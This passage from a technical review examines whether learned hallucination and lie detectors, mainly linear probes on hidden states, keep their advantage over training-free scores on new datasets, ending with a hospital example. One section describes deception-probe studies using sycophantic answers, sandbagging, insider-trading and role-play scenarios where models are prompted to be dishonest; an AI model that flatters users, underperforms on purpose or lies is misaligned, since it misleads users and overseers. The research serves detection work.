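A probe trained on a single dataset can fail on another even when one direction would work on both. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers: t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and e is 1 for a statement the user expects and −1 for one the user doesn't. In ordinary data, users expect true statements, so t and e are always equal. A probe that reads t, one that reads e and one that reads their sum all have a perfect AUROC, so this dataset can't show which is best. Now take a dataset in which users expect false statements, so that e is always −t. The probe that reads t still scores 1, the one that reads e scores 0, and the one that reads the sum scores 0.5 because the sum is always zero.

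Negation can make a detector fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". From the fourth layer on, they were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On the negated versions, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked nearly every true-false pair in the wrong order. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds, probably because a model needs several layers to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. The in-domain scores did not reveal the earlier probes' failure on negation.

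*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale with Llama-3.3-70B. The study used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Another dataset contains sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In an "expectation-inverted" dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The study also used role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios that others had developed to test deception probes.

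Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted data. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types. This reversal is partly due to how lies are defined, because a true statement counts as a lie when the user expects a false one. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe.

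This shows that at least one direction separates the two classes in all of these domains. Ying and colleagues found several such directions by removing each one from the hidden states and training again. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and 1.00 on insider trading. They also found directions that worked in only one domain, and others that worked in some. They conclude that both general and domain-specific directions exist, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two.

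Their geometric analysis weakens the evidence from low cosine similarity. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every direction equally, including the thousands in which hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues weight each direction by its variation in the test data:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect, any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The measure can't predict transfer to an unlabeled dataset, because it requires a probe trained on that dataset.

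#### Does success on all domains imply success on a new one?

The joint probe was trained on examples from every domain in its test, so its high scores are in-domain. They show that one probe can work on many domains if it is trained on all of them, but testing transfer would require leaving a domain out of training.

A probe trained on several datasets can succeed on all of them even if they share no signal. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their datasets, and it performed about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of seven separate ones. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere little when added, so their sum can work on all seven datasets and still be useless on an eighth. Ying and colleagues consider a similar possibility for their general directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the activations along most of the domain-specific directions slightly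 strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly weakened it.

For each of seven tasks, Azizian and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the other six. It always did substantially worse than a probe trained on the task itself. They then tried a more flexible detector, which sends each answer to some of 16 small networks. It did no better than the linear probe, even when they chose its settings using the task being tested.

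Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Confidence Manifold*. Their probes trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others, and joint training raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. They conclude that transfer across domains requires joint training. However, their probes judged right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets, while those of Azizian and colleagues judged answers the models wrote. Supplied wrong answers may be easier to recognise, as they were for DRIFT on HaluEval.

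#### Choosing data that separates the alternatives

If a shared direction exists, extra training data helps most when it breaks an association in the existing data. In the example with t and e, a few unexpected truths would be enough, whereas a million more ordinary statements would change nothing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied this to probes that seemed to detect whether a model was complying with its instructions instead of whether it was telling the truth. It added training examples in which the instructions conflict with the truth, and the resulting probe was the only one whose AUROC never fell below 0.900 across three models and two test conditions. This worked because the researchers already knew which association to break. Developers often don't, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

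Simplifying a probe can also remove information it needs on other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 that varied most on TriviaQA. The smaller probe looked nearly as good on TriviaQA and HaluEval, where it kept 85% and 95% of its advantage over chance, but it kept only 56% on PopQA.

### Different meanings of "wrong"

The remaining explanation is that the new dataset defines an error differently. RAGTruth and SQuAD, for example, use different definitions, but their texts also differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels. A clean test keeps the answers the same and changes only the labels.

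Stacey and colleagues did this with AlignScore, the automatic measure of factual agreement, and GPT-5, which rated each answer from 0 to 1 against the reference. They trained a SAPLMA probe with each kind of label and tested it with both. These are the PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B on PubMedQA, the medical dataset with long answers:

| Training labels | Test labels | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
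|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

On in-domain data, a probe trained on GPT-5's ratings scored 0.69 when GPT-5 also rated the test answers and −0.08 when AlignScore rated them. The probe and the answers were the same in both tests, yet the drop was as large as many of those caused by a new dataset. AlignScore gives low ratings to bare yes-or-no answers, which may be one reason the two raters disagree.

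With GPT-5's labels in both training and testing, the probe also transferred much better from summaries to medical questions, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.19 when AlignScore's labels were used for both, although the two figures measure slightly different things. In the leave-one-out test, however, the choice of training labels made no difference when GPT-5 rated the test answers (0.31 against 0.32). These figures come from a single dataset. Repeated training runs of this probe had a standard deviation of up to 0.10 on SciQ, the only dataset for which Stacey and colleagues report the spread separately, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

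The labels mattered less on short answers. When GPT-5 rated the test answers to SciQ and TriviaQA, training the probe on GPT-5's labels instead of AlignScore's raised the leave-one-out score from 0.61 to 0.72. It also raised the in-domain score from 0.74 to 0.86, so the probe's score still dropped about as much on the new dataset.

None of this shows which labels are closer to the truth. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers without knowing their scores, and Stacey and colleagues used the 50 pairs per dataset for which this person had a preference. For each measure, they took the share of pairs on which it agreed with the person and subtracted the share on which it disagreed. AlignScore got 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA, while GPT-5 got 0.80 on SciQ and 0.94 on TriviaQA. On XSum's news summaries, AlignScore got 0.32 and GPT-5 got 0.52, but with so few pairs the difference could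 be due to chance. They did not check PubMedQA, where the choice of labels had a large effect.

The same labelling rule can also affect datasets differently. Bhandari and colleagues marked an answer as right if it roughly matched the reference text, so a model was marked wrong when it asked which of several people or things a question meant. Models asked this often on PopQA but far less often on TriviaQA, so a probe trained on TriviaQA had few chances to learn that such a request counts as an error. If the probe gave the request a low error score, the test would count this as a failure of the probe, although many users would not consider the request a mistake.

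If the labels are the problem, the developer has to relabel the existing training answers by the rule that matters for the product. Changing the detector or collecting more questions won't help. Relabeling often takes less work than building a new dataset, because the questions, answers and hidden states can stay the same.

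## Which learned detectors keep their advantage

A learned detector keeps its advantage if it beats the best training-free detector on a dataset it was not trained on. Better labels, more varied training data and better-chosen inputs can all raise its score on such a dataset, but a higher score is a reason to use the detector only if no simpler method scores as well.

Requiring a learned detector to beat the best training-free detector on each dataset is slightly too strict, because the best one varies by dataset and a developer without labels can't know which to pick. A learned detector that reliably beat a fixed choice, such as MSP, would still be useful. Many transfer tests include no training-free detector, so their results can't show whether a learned detector beats one.

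SpikeScore meets the standard on average, but it needs 19 more answers for each answer it checks. Researchers have also tried changing the detector's inputs, combining existing uncertainty scores, training on more varied data, and falling back on token probabilities when an input looks unfamiliar.

### Fewer, more general inputs

A hidden state contains thousands of activations, and many of them reflect the subject or format of the text. A probe that reads only a few summary numbers has less opportunity to learn those features. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Signals to Transfer* by giving the same linear probe 19 kinds of input. They used seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% of them for training.

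The most successful compressed input, Internal Variance, consists of only three numbers. One is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model hesitates between many tokens. The other two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For example, circular variance is

1 − length of the average over layers of (h / length of h)

where h is a layer's hidden state, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If the states of all layers point in the same direction, the result is 0. With two layers whose states are at right angles, the average vector has length 0.71, so the result is 0.29. The third number, based on the covariance between layers, grows when the layers' states vary widely and have little in common.

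The seven datasets fall into three formats: short answers, yes-or-no answers and multiple choice. In the transfer tests, Srey and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on others with the same or a different format. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Input to the linear probe | In-domain (five models) | New dataset, same format (Qwen-3-8B) | New format (Qwen-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
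| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention ratios (Lookback Lens) | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

Raw hidden states and attention ratios lead both in-domain and on a new dataset with a familiar format. Internal Variance leads only when the format changes, but by a large margin. Srey and colleagues found the same general pattern with Gemma-3-12B, although many individual inputs ranked differently.

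The table has no training-free row, so it can't show whether Internal Variance meets the standard. Even the average token probability in the last row went through a fitted probe, and fitting can make a useful score worse. A probe on a single number mostly learns whether a high value is a good or a bad sign, which may differ between datasets. For instance, the probe on entropy alone scored 0.421 on new formats, worse than guessing.

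The same problem can make an input look better than it is. Used alone, the covariance measure averaged 0.529 in-domain over the five models, but 0.661 on new formats with Qwen-3-8B. Srey and colleagues don't regard this as a real improvement. They found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, so a probe trained on another dataset could happen to rank them in the right order when the in-domain probe did not.

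#### How many labels a probe needs

Srey and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for Qwen-3-8B. With informative inputs such as hidden states, 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to recover most of the in-domain performance. Developers who can label answers from their own product could label that many in perhaps a day or two.

Extra labels helped detectors much less on datasets they were not trained on. In a separate experiment, Srey and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on factual claims from biographies. Going from 64 to 256 labelled claims raised the AUROC on new claims from the same set of biographies from 0.648 to 0.782. On eight other sets of texts, the AUROC rose only from 0.581 to 0.620. A small neural network trained on 128 claims did slightly better than a linear probe on the original set (0.737 against 0.724) and worse on the others (0.572 against 0.608).

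#### From benchmarks to open-ended text

The other texts come from a test that does include training-free detectors. Three models wrote freely about 500 people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite split the texts into single claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled each claim. Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven benchmark datasets together, about 7,000 answers, and applied them to these claims. The subject, length and format of the text were therefore new, as was the source of the labels. These are average AUROCs over the eight sets of texts:

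| Detector | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Best of six benchmark-trained detectors | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.664 |
| Entropy, training-free | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Best of six training-free detectors | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.662 |

The probe on Internal Variance beats the hidden-state probe with all three models, which supports the case for compressed inputs. But it doesn't beat entropy with any of them. Entropy is one of its three inputs, so training on 7,000 labelled answers and adding two measures of the hidden states brought no gain here over entropy alone.

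The best detectors of each kind score nearly the same. The benchmark-trained detectors are ahead by 0.003 and 0.002 with two models and behind by 0.012 with Gemma, with standard errors of about 0.01. Srey and colleagues describe the two groups as broadly competitive and recommend the trained probes as a starting point for further training. They also point out that the probes need only one answer, though this is also true of entropy.

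The labels make the absolute scores uncertain. GPT-5.4-Mini had reference texts only for the biographies used in training, where it had to mark every unsupported detail as wrong. For Qwen-3-8B, GPT-5.4-Mini accepted 33% of the claims in those biographies and 67% in the other set of biographies. Part of the drop for probes trained on biographies may therefore reflect a stricter definition of an error in their training data. This doesn't affect the comparison between entropy and the benchmark-trained probes in the same way, since neither used the labels from the training biographies.

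### Learned combinations of uncertainty scores

A learned detector can take training-free scores as its inputs. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) call such a detector a supervised ensemble in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* For short answers, the ensemble uses 17 scores between 0 and 1. Some come from token probabilities, some from the agreement between the answer and ten further samples, and two from the model's assessment of its own answer. A classifier such as logistic regression learns how much weight to give each score.

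Chauhan and colleagues tested the ensembles on four commercial models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets covering short answers, computer code and long factual texts. In-domain, the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 model-dataset combinations. The gain averaged about 0.03 on the short-answer datasets and reached 0.07 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on one set of mathematics problems.

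For the transfer tests, they trained on one dataset and tested on a related one:

- two sets of mathematics problems, OpenR1-Math and BigMath, in both directions;
- two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, in both directions;
- two kinds of programming problem, in one direction only;
- texts about rivers and texts about edible mushrooms, in both directions.

With four models, this makes 28 transfers. The ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of them, tied in two, and lost by at most 0.02 in the other three. It scored at most 0.03 lower than an ensemble trained on the test dataset, and in 13 cases it scored no lower.

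This result meets the standard against a demanding baseline. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score for each dataset using the test labels, which no developer would have. They also report the best of four ways of combining the scores, so the ensembles had some of the same benefit, but with fewer options to choose from.

However, these transfers all stay within one field. Ensembles trained on mathematics problems were tested on other mathematics problems, and the texts about rivers and mushrooms came from the same question template and used Wikipedia as the reference. Nobody trained an ensemble on mathematics and tested it on factual questions. Chauhan and colleagues warn that the losses could be much larger between fields, or when an ensemble trained on one model's answers is used to check another's.

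Their own results show why changing the model is risky. On SimpleQA, the best score based on a single answer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o and 0.542 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An ensemble trained on GPT-4o's answers would probably weight such scores heavily, although they are almost useless for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

Within one field and one model, the ensembles transfer better than most probes, perhaps because every input is already an estimate of confidence, so a high value usually means the same thing in both datasets. The classifier also has to learn only 17 weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the short-answer tests, logistic regression needed only 200 to 300 labelled answers to reach its full performance.

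The ensemble's main drawback is the computation it needs, because most of its gain depends on sampling. In in-domain tests on short answers, an ensemble of scores that need no access to token probabilities beat the best of those scores in 19 of 20 cases. An ensemble that used only token probabilities from a single answer beat the best such score in 11 of 20. A developer who can't spare the computation for ten further samples per answer therefore has little to gain from an ensemble.

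### More varied training

A probe trained on many datasets is more likely to find a shared signal of correctness, if one exists. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets in 17 groups of similar tasks and trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the groups. They then tested the probes on the eight datasets in the other three groups, which covered short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

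For comparison, they also trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. With LLaMA2-7B, it was right on 82% of new TruthfulQA items but only 54% of the items in the eight test datasets, where 50% is chance. The probes trained on 41 datasets reached about 70%:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Self-assessment | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
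| The same, plus the other datasets of the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| The same, plus the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% | 67.5% |

The direction of the difference-of-means probe is the average activations of right answers minus those of wrong answers. The two baselines in the last columns also used some labelled examples, as demonstrations in the prompt and to set the threshold on the answer probability.

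The middle row is a leave-one-dataset-out test. Adding other datasets for the same task improved logistic regression by only 2 points, while adding the test dataset itself improved it by another 8. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, but accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks in training.

On average, both probes beat the baselines on unfamiliar tasks, so they meet the standard, at least against these two baselines. But the difference-of-means probe beat the better baseline by at most 2 points on each of the three sets of factual questions. Its larger leads were on the summaries and one of the sentence-completion sets. The lead also varied with the model, from 12.8 points with Mistral-7B to 1.2 points with LLaMA2-13B.

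Also, none of the wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues took wrong options from multiple-choice questions, changed details at random, or had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write convincing falsehoods. The results for XSum's news summaries suggest that these falsehoods had features specific to each dataset. When the CNN/DailyMail summaries were added to the training data, the difference-of-means probe's accuracy on XSum fell from 75.8% to 67.7%. The accuracy of a version of the language model retrained as a detector fell from 78.7% to 58.2%, although it reached 96.2% after training on XSum itself.

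#### A second view of the same answer

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, also trained detectors on several datasets, but used answers the models wrote. Their method, LaaB, adds a second task to the training. After answering a question, the model judges whether its answer is right by replying "Yes" or "No". One detector predicts whether the answer is right, and another predicts whether the judgment is right.

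The answer and the judgment have the same label if the model says "Yes" and opposite labels if it says "No". Suppose the model wrongly places Tiztoutine in Niger. If it then says "Yes", the judgment is also wrong, but if it says "No", the judgment is right. Training penalises the detectors for breaking this rule. When the answer detector gives a 0.8 probability of error, for example, the judgment detector should give 0.8 after a "Yes" and 0.2 after a "No". This makes features that predict errors in only one of the two views less useful, which may discourage the detectors from relying on some shortcuts. Only the answer detector is needed after training, so LaaB adds no computation in use.

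In a leave-one-dataset-out test with Llama-3.1-8B, Mi and colleagues added LaaB to three detectors, which read hidden states, attention ratios or token probabilities at every layer. It improved 10 of the 12 scores. The table shows the results for SAPLMA, which reads hidden states. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, in percent. The last column comes from the main experiment in the same paper, because the leave-one-dataset-out test has no training-free detector:

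| Test dataset | SAPLMA, in-domain | SAPLMA, held out | SAPLMA with LaaB, held out | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.1 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| NQ-Open | 73.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| HaluEval | 75.7 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| Average | 73.9 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 70.1 |

LaaB recovered about 3 of the 8 points that SAPLMA lost on held-out datasets. On three of the four datasets, SAPLMA with LaaB still scored lower than SelfCheckGPT, which compares 15 sampled answers. The attention-based detector with LaaB beat SelfCheckGPT on MMLU, scoring 63.6, but its average of 68.5 was lower than SelfCheckGPT's.

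This comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned detectors, because Mi and colleagues set SelfCheckGPT's threshold on labelled answers from each test dataset, and macro-F1 depends heavily on the threshold. AUROCs would show whether the held-out detectors ranked the answers worse or only had unsuitable thresholds. The paper also doesn't report how well token probabilities alone would have done. LaaB clearly improves transfer, but there is no good evidence that it restores the learned detectors' advantage over training-free ones.

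#### A narrow task on new subjects

The evidence is stronger for the probes of Obeso and colleagues, which detect invented names, dates and citations, because they clearly beat a training-free entropy score on HealthBench. The subject was new to the probes, but they still judged one name, date or citation at a time, and the labels came from the same procedure as in training. A developer who needs warnings about invented citations could therefore reasonably use such a probe on new subjects, but the result is not evidence that it can judge whether a whole summary is accurate.

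Training on multiple subjects also seemed to help step checkers with unfamiliar logic problems, though VersaPRM did no better on these problems than a prompted model of similar size.

#### Removing shortcuts from a single dataset

Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA alone. To discourage shortcuts, they labelled whether an added "True" or "False" was accurate. Probes trained on these labels did better than probes trained on ordinary ones in five of six transfers. Their AUROCs on the new datasets were 0.57 to 0.74, but the paper compares them only with other probes, so they may or may not be better than token probabilities.

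Bhandari and colleagues' small neural network did better than all three kinds of linear probe in five of the six transfers. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, where a difference-of-means probe did best, scoring 0.672 to the network's 0.573. The same probe had the lowest score of the four detectors on the TriviaQA validation data, 0.541 compared with the network's 0.792, so a developer who had only TriviaQA would have rejected it.

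The network's success also seems to contradict Srey and colleagues' finding that larger classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 examples for each model and Srey and colleagues had about 800 per dataset. The labels may explain more, because whether "True" is accurate depends on the combination of the answer and the added word. A linear probe can detect this only if the model has already combined the two in its hidden state, whereas a neural network can do some of the combining itself.

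In use, the software has to add one of the two words before the probe can score an answer. Without the added word, the network still reached 0.703 on TriviaQA with Gemma-2-2B but did no better than chance with the other two models.

### Falling back on token probabilities

A detector could also keep its in-domain advantage and avoid large losses elsewhere by recognising unfamiliar inputs. Stacey and colleagues built such a detector, called Hybrid Back-Off, from the middle-layer SAPLMA probe and MSP. It relies more on MSP the further an answer lies from the training data.

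The detector measures this distance with the Mahalanobis distance of the answer's hidden state, and ranks the result among the distances of the N training examples. If the answer has rank r, counting from the nearest, then

R = r / (N + 1)

weight of MSP = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight of the probe = 1 − weight of MSP

The probe's score and the MSP score are on different scales, so the detector first converts each to a rank between 0 and 1 within the test set. A higher rank means a more suspect answer.

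Take an answer that ranks 360th among 1,800 training examples and itself. R is 360/1,801, or about 0.2, so MSP gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe a weight of 0.3. If the probe ranks the answer at 0.9 and MSP ranks it at 0.4, the combined score is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

If the same answer had ranked 1,440th, R would be about 0.8. The detector would then ignore the probe and return 0.4.

MSP has most of the influence even on familiar data. If the test answers come from the same source as the training answers, their values of R should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the answers then use MSP alone, and the other half give it an average weight of 0.75, so the probe has only one-eighth of the total weight. This small contribution is still valuable. These are the PRRs on ProbeDrift's three short-answer datasets:

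| Model and detector | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 in each |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 in each |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

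With both models, the combination is better in-domain than either of its parts. In the three settings with the least similar training data, it matches MSP, presumably because nearly all the answers were far enough from the training data that the detector did not use the probe. This avoids the probe's large losses, but MSP alone gives the same scores without any training.

The leave-one-out test is the only out-of-domain setting in which the probe made a difference. It raised the score by 0.04 with Llama and lowered it by 0.03 with Gemma. Distance from the training data measures only how similar an answer's hidden states are to those the probe was trained on. With nine datasets in training, some answers from the tenth can be close to the training data even though the probe is wrong about them.

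By the standard set above, Hybrid Back-Off beats MSP in one of eight out-of-domain comparisons, ties in six and loses in one. The win may be slightly inflated, because Stacey and colleagues chose between two versions of the method using SciQ, one of the three test datasets. Ranking the scores within the test set also requires all the answers at once. A product that checks answers one at a time would need a stored collection of earlier answers to rank each new one against.

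Hybrid Back-Off fails on long answers because MSP fails there. In-domain, the probe alone scored 0.32 with both Gemma and Llama, but combining it with MSP reduced the score to 0.03 with Gemma and 0.20 with Llama. Outside the training data, Hybrid Back-Off scored between −0.10 and 0.03. Another training-free detector could replace MSP, but none of those tested on ProbeDrift's long answers worked well with both models.

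## Choosing what to hold out, and what the test cannot show

No detector described so far keeps its advantage under every kind of change, so developers have to test for the changes their own product will bring. New examples from the same source are enough if the questions, the answering model and the definition of an error will all stay the same. Otherwise, the test should hold out whatever will be new in use:

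| What will be new in use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| Only the individual examples | Random examples, keeping all answers to one question together |
| Later months of the same product | The most recent answers |
| A new source of questions | Each dataset in turn |
| A new subject or task | All datasets on that subject or task |
| A new answering model | All of that model's answers, and the test questions |
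| A new standard of correctness | The labelling method |

Leaving out a whole category of datasets instead of a single dataset can change the result a great deal. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the detector's accuracy on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1%. It fell to 44.6% when he left out both. The higher figure estimates accuracy on a new collection of harmful requests when the detector has trained on similar ones, and the lower figure estimates it when the detector has not. For the other categories, accuracy differed by less than 4 points between the two designs. On the email attacks in LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other datasets of hidden instructions were also left out.

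When choosing which datasets to hold out, it is easy to overlook how the answers were labelled. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to computer code and software tool use, with all answers labelled by GPT-4o-mini. The study ran only in-domain tests. A leave-one-dataset-out test on this collection would change the questions and often the task but keep the same judge, so a detector that had learned the judge's habits would benefit from them on every held-out dataset. Other studies define errors differently. *CHORD* (2026) counts an answer as truthful if the model openly declines to answer, whereas *OpenHalDet* leaves such answers out.

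### A leak inside a hold-out

Most probes read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so a new answering model requires a new probe. *Grounding Probes* avoids this with an observer, a separate language model that reads the source text, the question and the finished answer. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. It uses only text from the answering model, so one probe can check answers from any model. On RAGTruth, four observers had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 when the answers of six models were pooled. When AUROC was calculated separately for each of the six models, the best observer averaged 0.857.

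All six models were in the training data, so these scores don't show how well the probe would do on answers from a new model. The researchers therefore retrained it without one model's answers and tested it on those answers. But in RAGTruth, all six models received every source text, so with GPT-4's answers removed, the training data still contains the other five models' answers to each of GPT-4's test prompts. Models often fail on the same prompts, so a probe could score well by learning from these answers which prompts tend to cause errors.

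With the shared prompts still in training, a probe trained without a model's answers appeared to do very slightly better on that model than one trained with them, with a change in average AUROC of +0.002 to +0.004 depending on the observer. When the researchers also removed the test prompts from training, the change was −0.003, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 that reflects differences between the six models. In a control run, keeping the training sets equal in size changed the average by only +0.001.

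The leak therefore made almost no difference here. The intervals allow a loss of up to about 0.02, which would still be small compared with most losses on new datasets. However, all six models date from 2023 and the same annotation rules applied to all of them, so a much newer model might cause a larger loss. Other detectors might also gain more from shared prompts, especially those that, unlike this probe, read the question's tokens.

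*CHORD* prevents the leak by splitting the questions into training, validation and test sets before any model answers them. To test on new models, it leaves a whole family of models out of training and uses only that family's answers to the test questions.

### A hospital with 200 labelled answers

Suppose a hospital uses Llama-3.1-8B to answer staff questions about its treatment guidelines. Clinicians have labelled 200 answers and found 60 wrong. The hospital can rely on token probability, buy a ready-made detector or train its own probe. It plans to use the detector for the same model and the same kind of question, so it only needs to hold out examples.

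Token probability and the ready-made detector need no training on these answers, so the hospital can test both on all 200. For its own probe, it can use five-fold cross-validation, training on 160 answers and testing on the other 40 in each of five rounds. Answers about the same guideline should go into the same fold, or the probe could do well by memorizing which guidelines lead to errors. Training a probe on so few answers is reasonable, since Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labels gave a probe most of its in-domain performance.

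The hospital would learn much less from a single split. With 12 wrong answers among 40, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.93. Using all 200 answers reduces the standard error to about 0.04. Larger collections can have the same problem. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with 693 labelled pairs of biomedical claims and evidence, but its split leaves only 106 for testing.

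If the answers are short, the AUROCs might be 0.78 for the hospital's probe, 0.75 for token probability and 0.68 for the ready-made detector. The probe's lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The hospital can check by repeatedly drawing 200 answers at random from its sample, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. If the lead often disappears, token probability is the sensible choice because it never needs retraining.

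If the answers are long explanations, detecting errors by token probability may work little better than chance, as it did on ProbeDrift's long answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would then clearly outperform token probability, with an AUROC of 0.52, and the hospital would have good reason to train one.

The hospital also needs to know how many errors the detector would miss. If it misses 12 of the 60 errors at the chosen threshold, the miss rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 30%. When a missed error could harm a patient, 200 labels may be enough to choose a detector but not to rely on it.

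None of this applies to a department that the 200 answers don't cover. If the answers come from several departments, the hospital can hold out each department in turn. Otherwise, it has to label some answers from the new department.

### When in-domain testing is enough

A hospital doesn't need a detector that also works on legal contracts. If the hospital's questions and model stay the same and labels are cheap, training a detector on the model's answers to those questions will probably work better than looking for one that transfers. In that case, a poor score on a held-out dataset is no reason to reject the detector.

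*Grounding Probes* supports this view. It compares probes trained on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth with probes trained on between 100,000 and 428,619 question-answering examples, which had no source texts and were labelled by word overlap. On RAGTruth's test answers, the probes trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, and the others had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723. The probes also differed in other ways, but the gap was still 0.08 to 0.21 after the researchers removed the largest of these differences.

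The argument assumes that nothing important changes, and even small technical changes can matter. *Grounding Probes* reports that AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the observer was accidentally run at a different numerical precision than in training.

A detector's threshold can also work less well when the answering model improves. At a threshold of 0.5, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 over all six models, but only about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which made errors in about 10% of their answers. F1 tends to fall when errors become rarer, even if the detector ranks answers equally well. The probe's AUROC was still above 0.8 on both models, but users would see more false alarms for every real error, so the developer would have to choose a new threshold.

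Retraining the same kind of detector for a new model doesn't always make it better than a simpler method. In Li and colleagues' in-domain tests on question answering, the semantic-entropy probe averaged an AUROC of 0.81 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.76 for perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities and needs no training. With Llama-3.2-3B, the probe averaged 0.66 and perplexity 0.71. A developer who switched to the smaller model and retrained the probe would have had a worse detector than perplexity.

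Developers can't detect such changes from the old in-domain score, so those who rely on retraining have to keep labelling new answers and test on the most recent ones. With 200 answers a month, 60 of them wrong, a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.75 is no larger than the standard error of the difference, so it could go unnoticed for months. Held-out datasets are useful even to these developers, for roughly estimating how badly a detector might do between a change and the next retraining.

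### How much the choice of datasets matters

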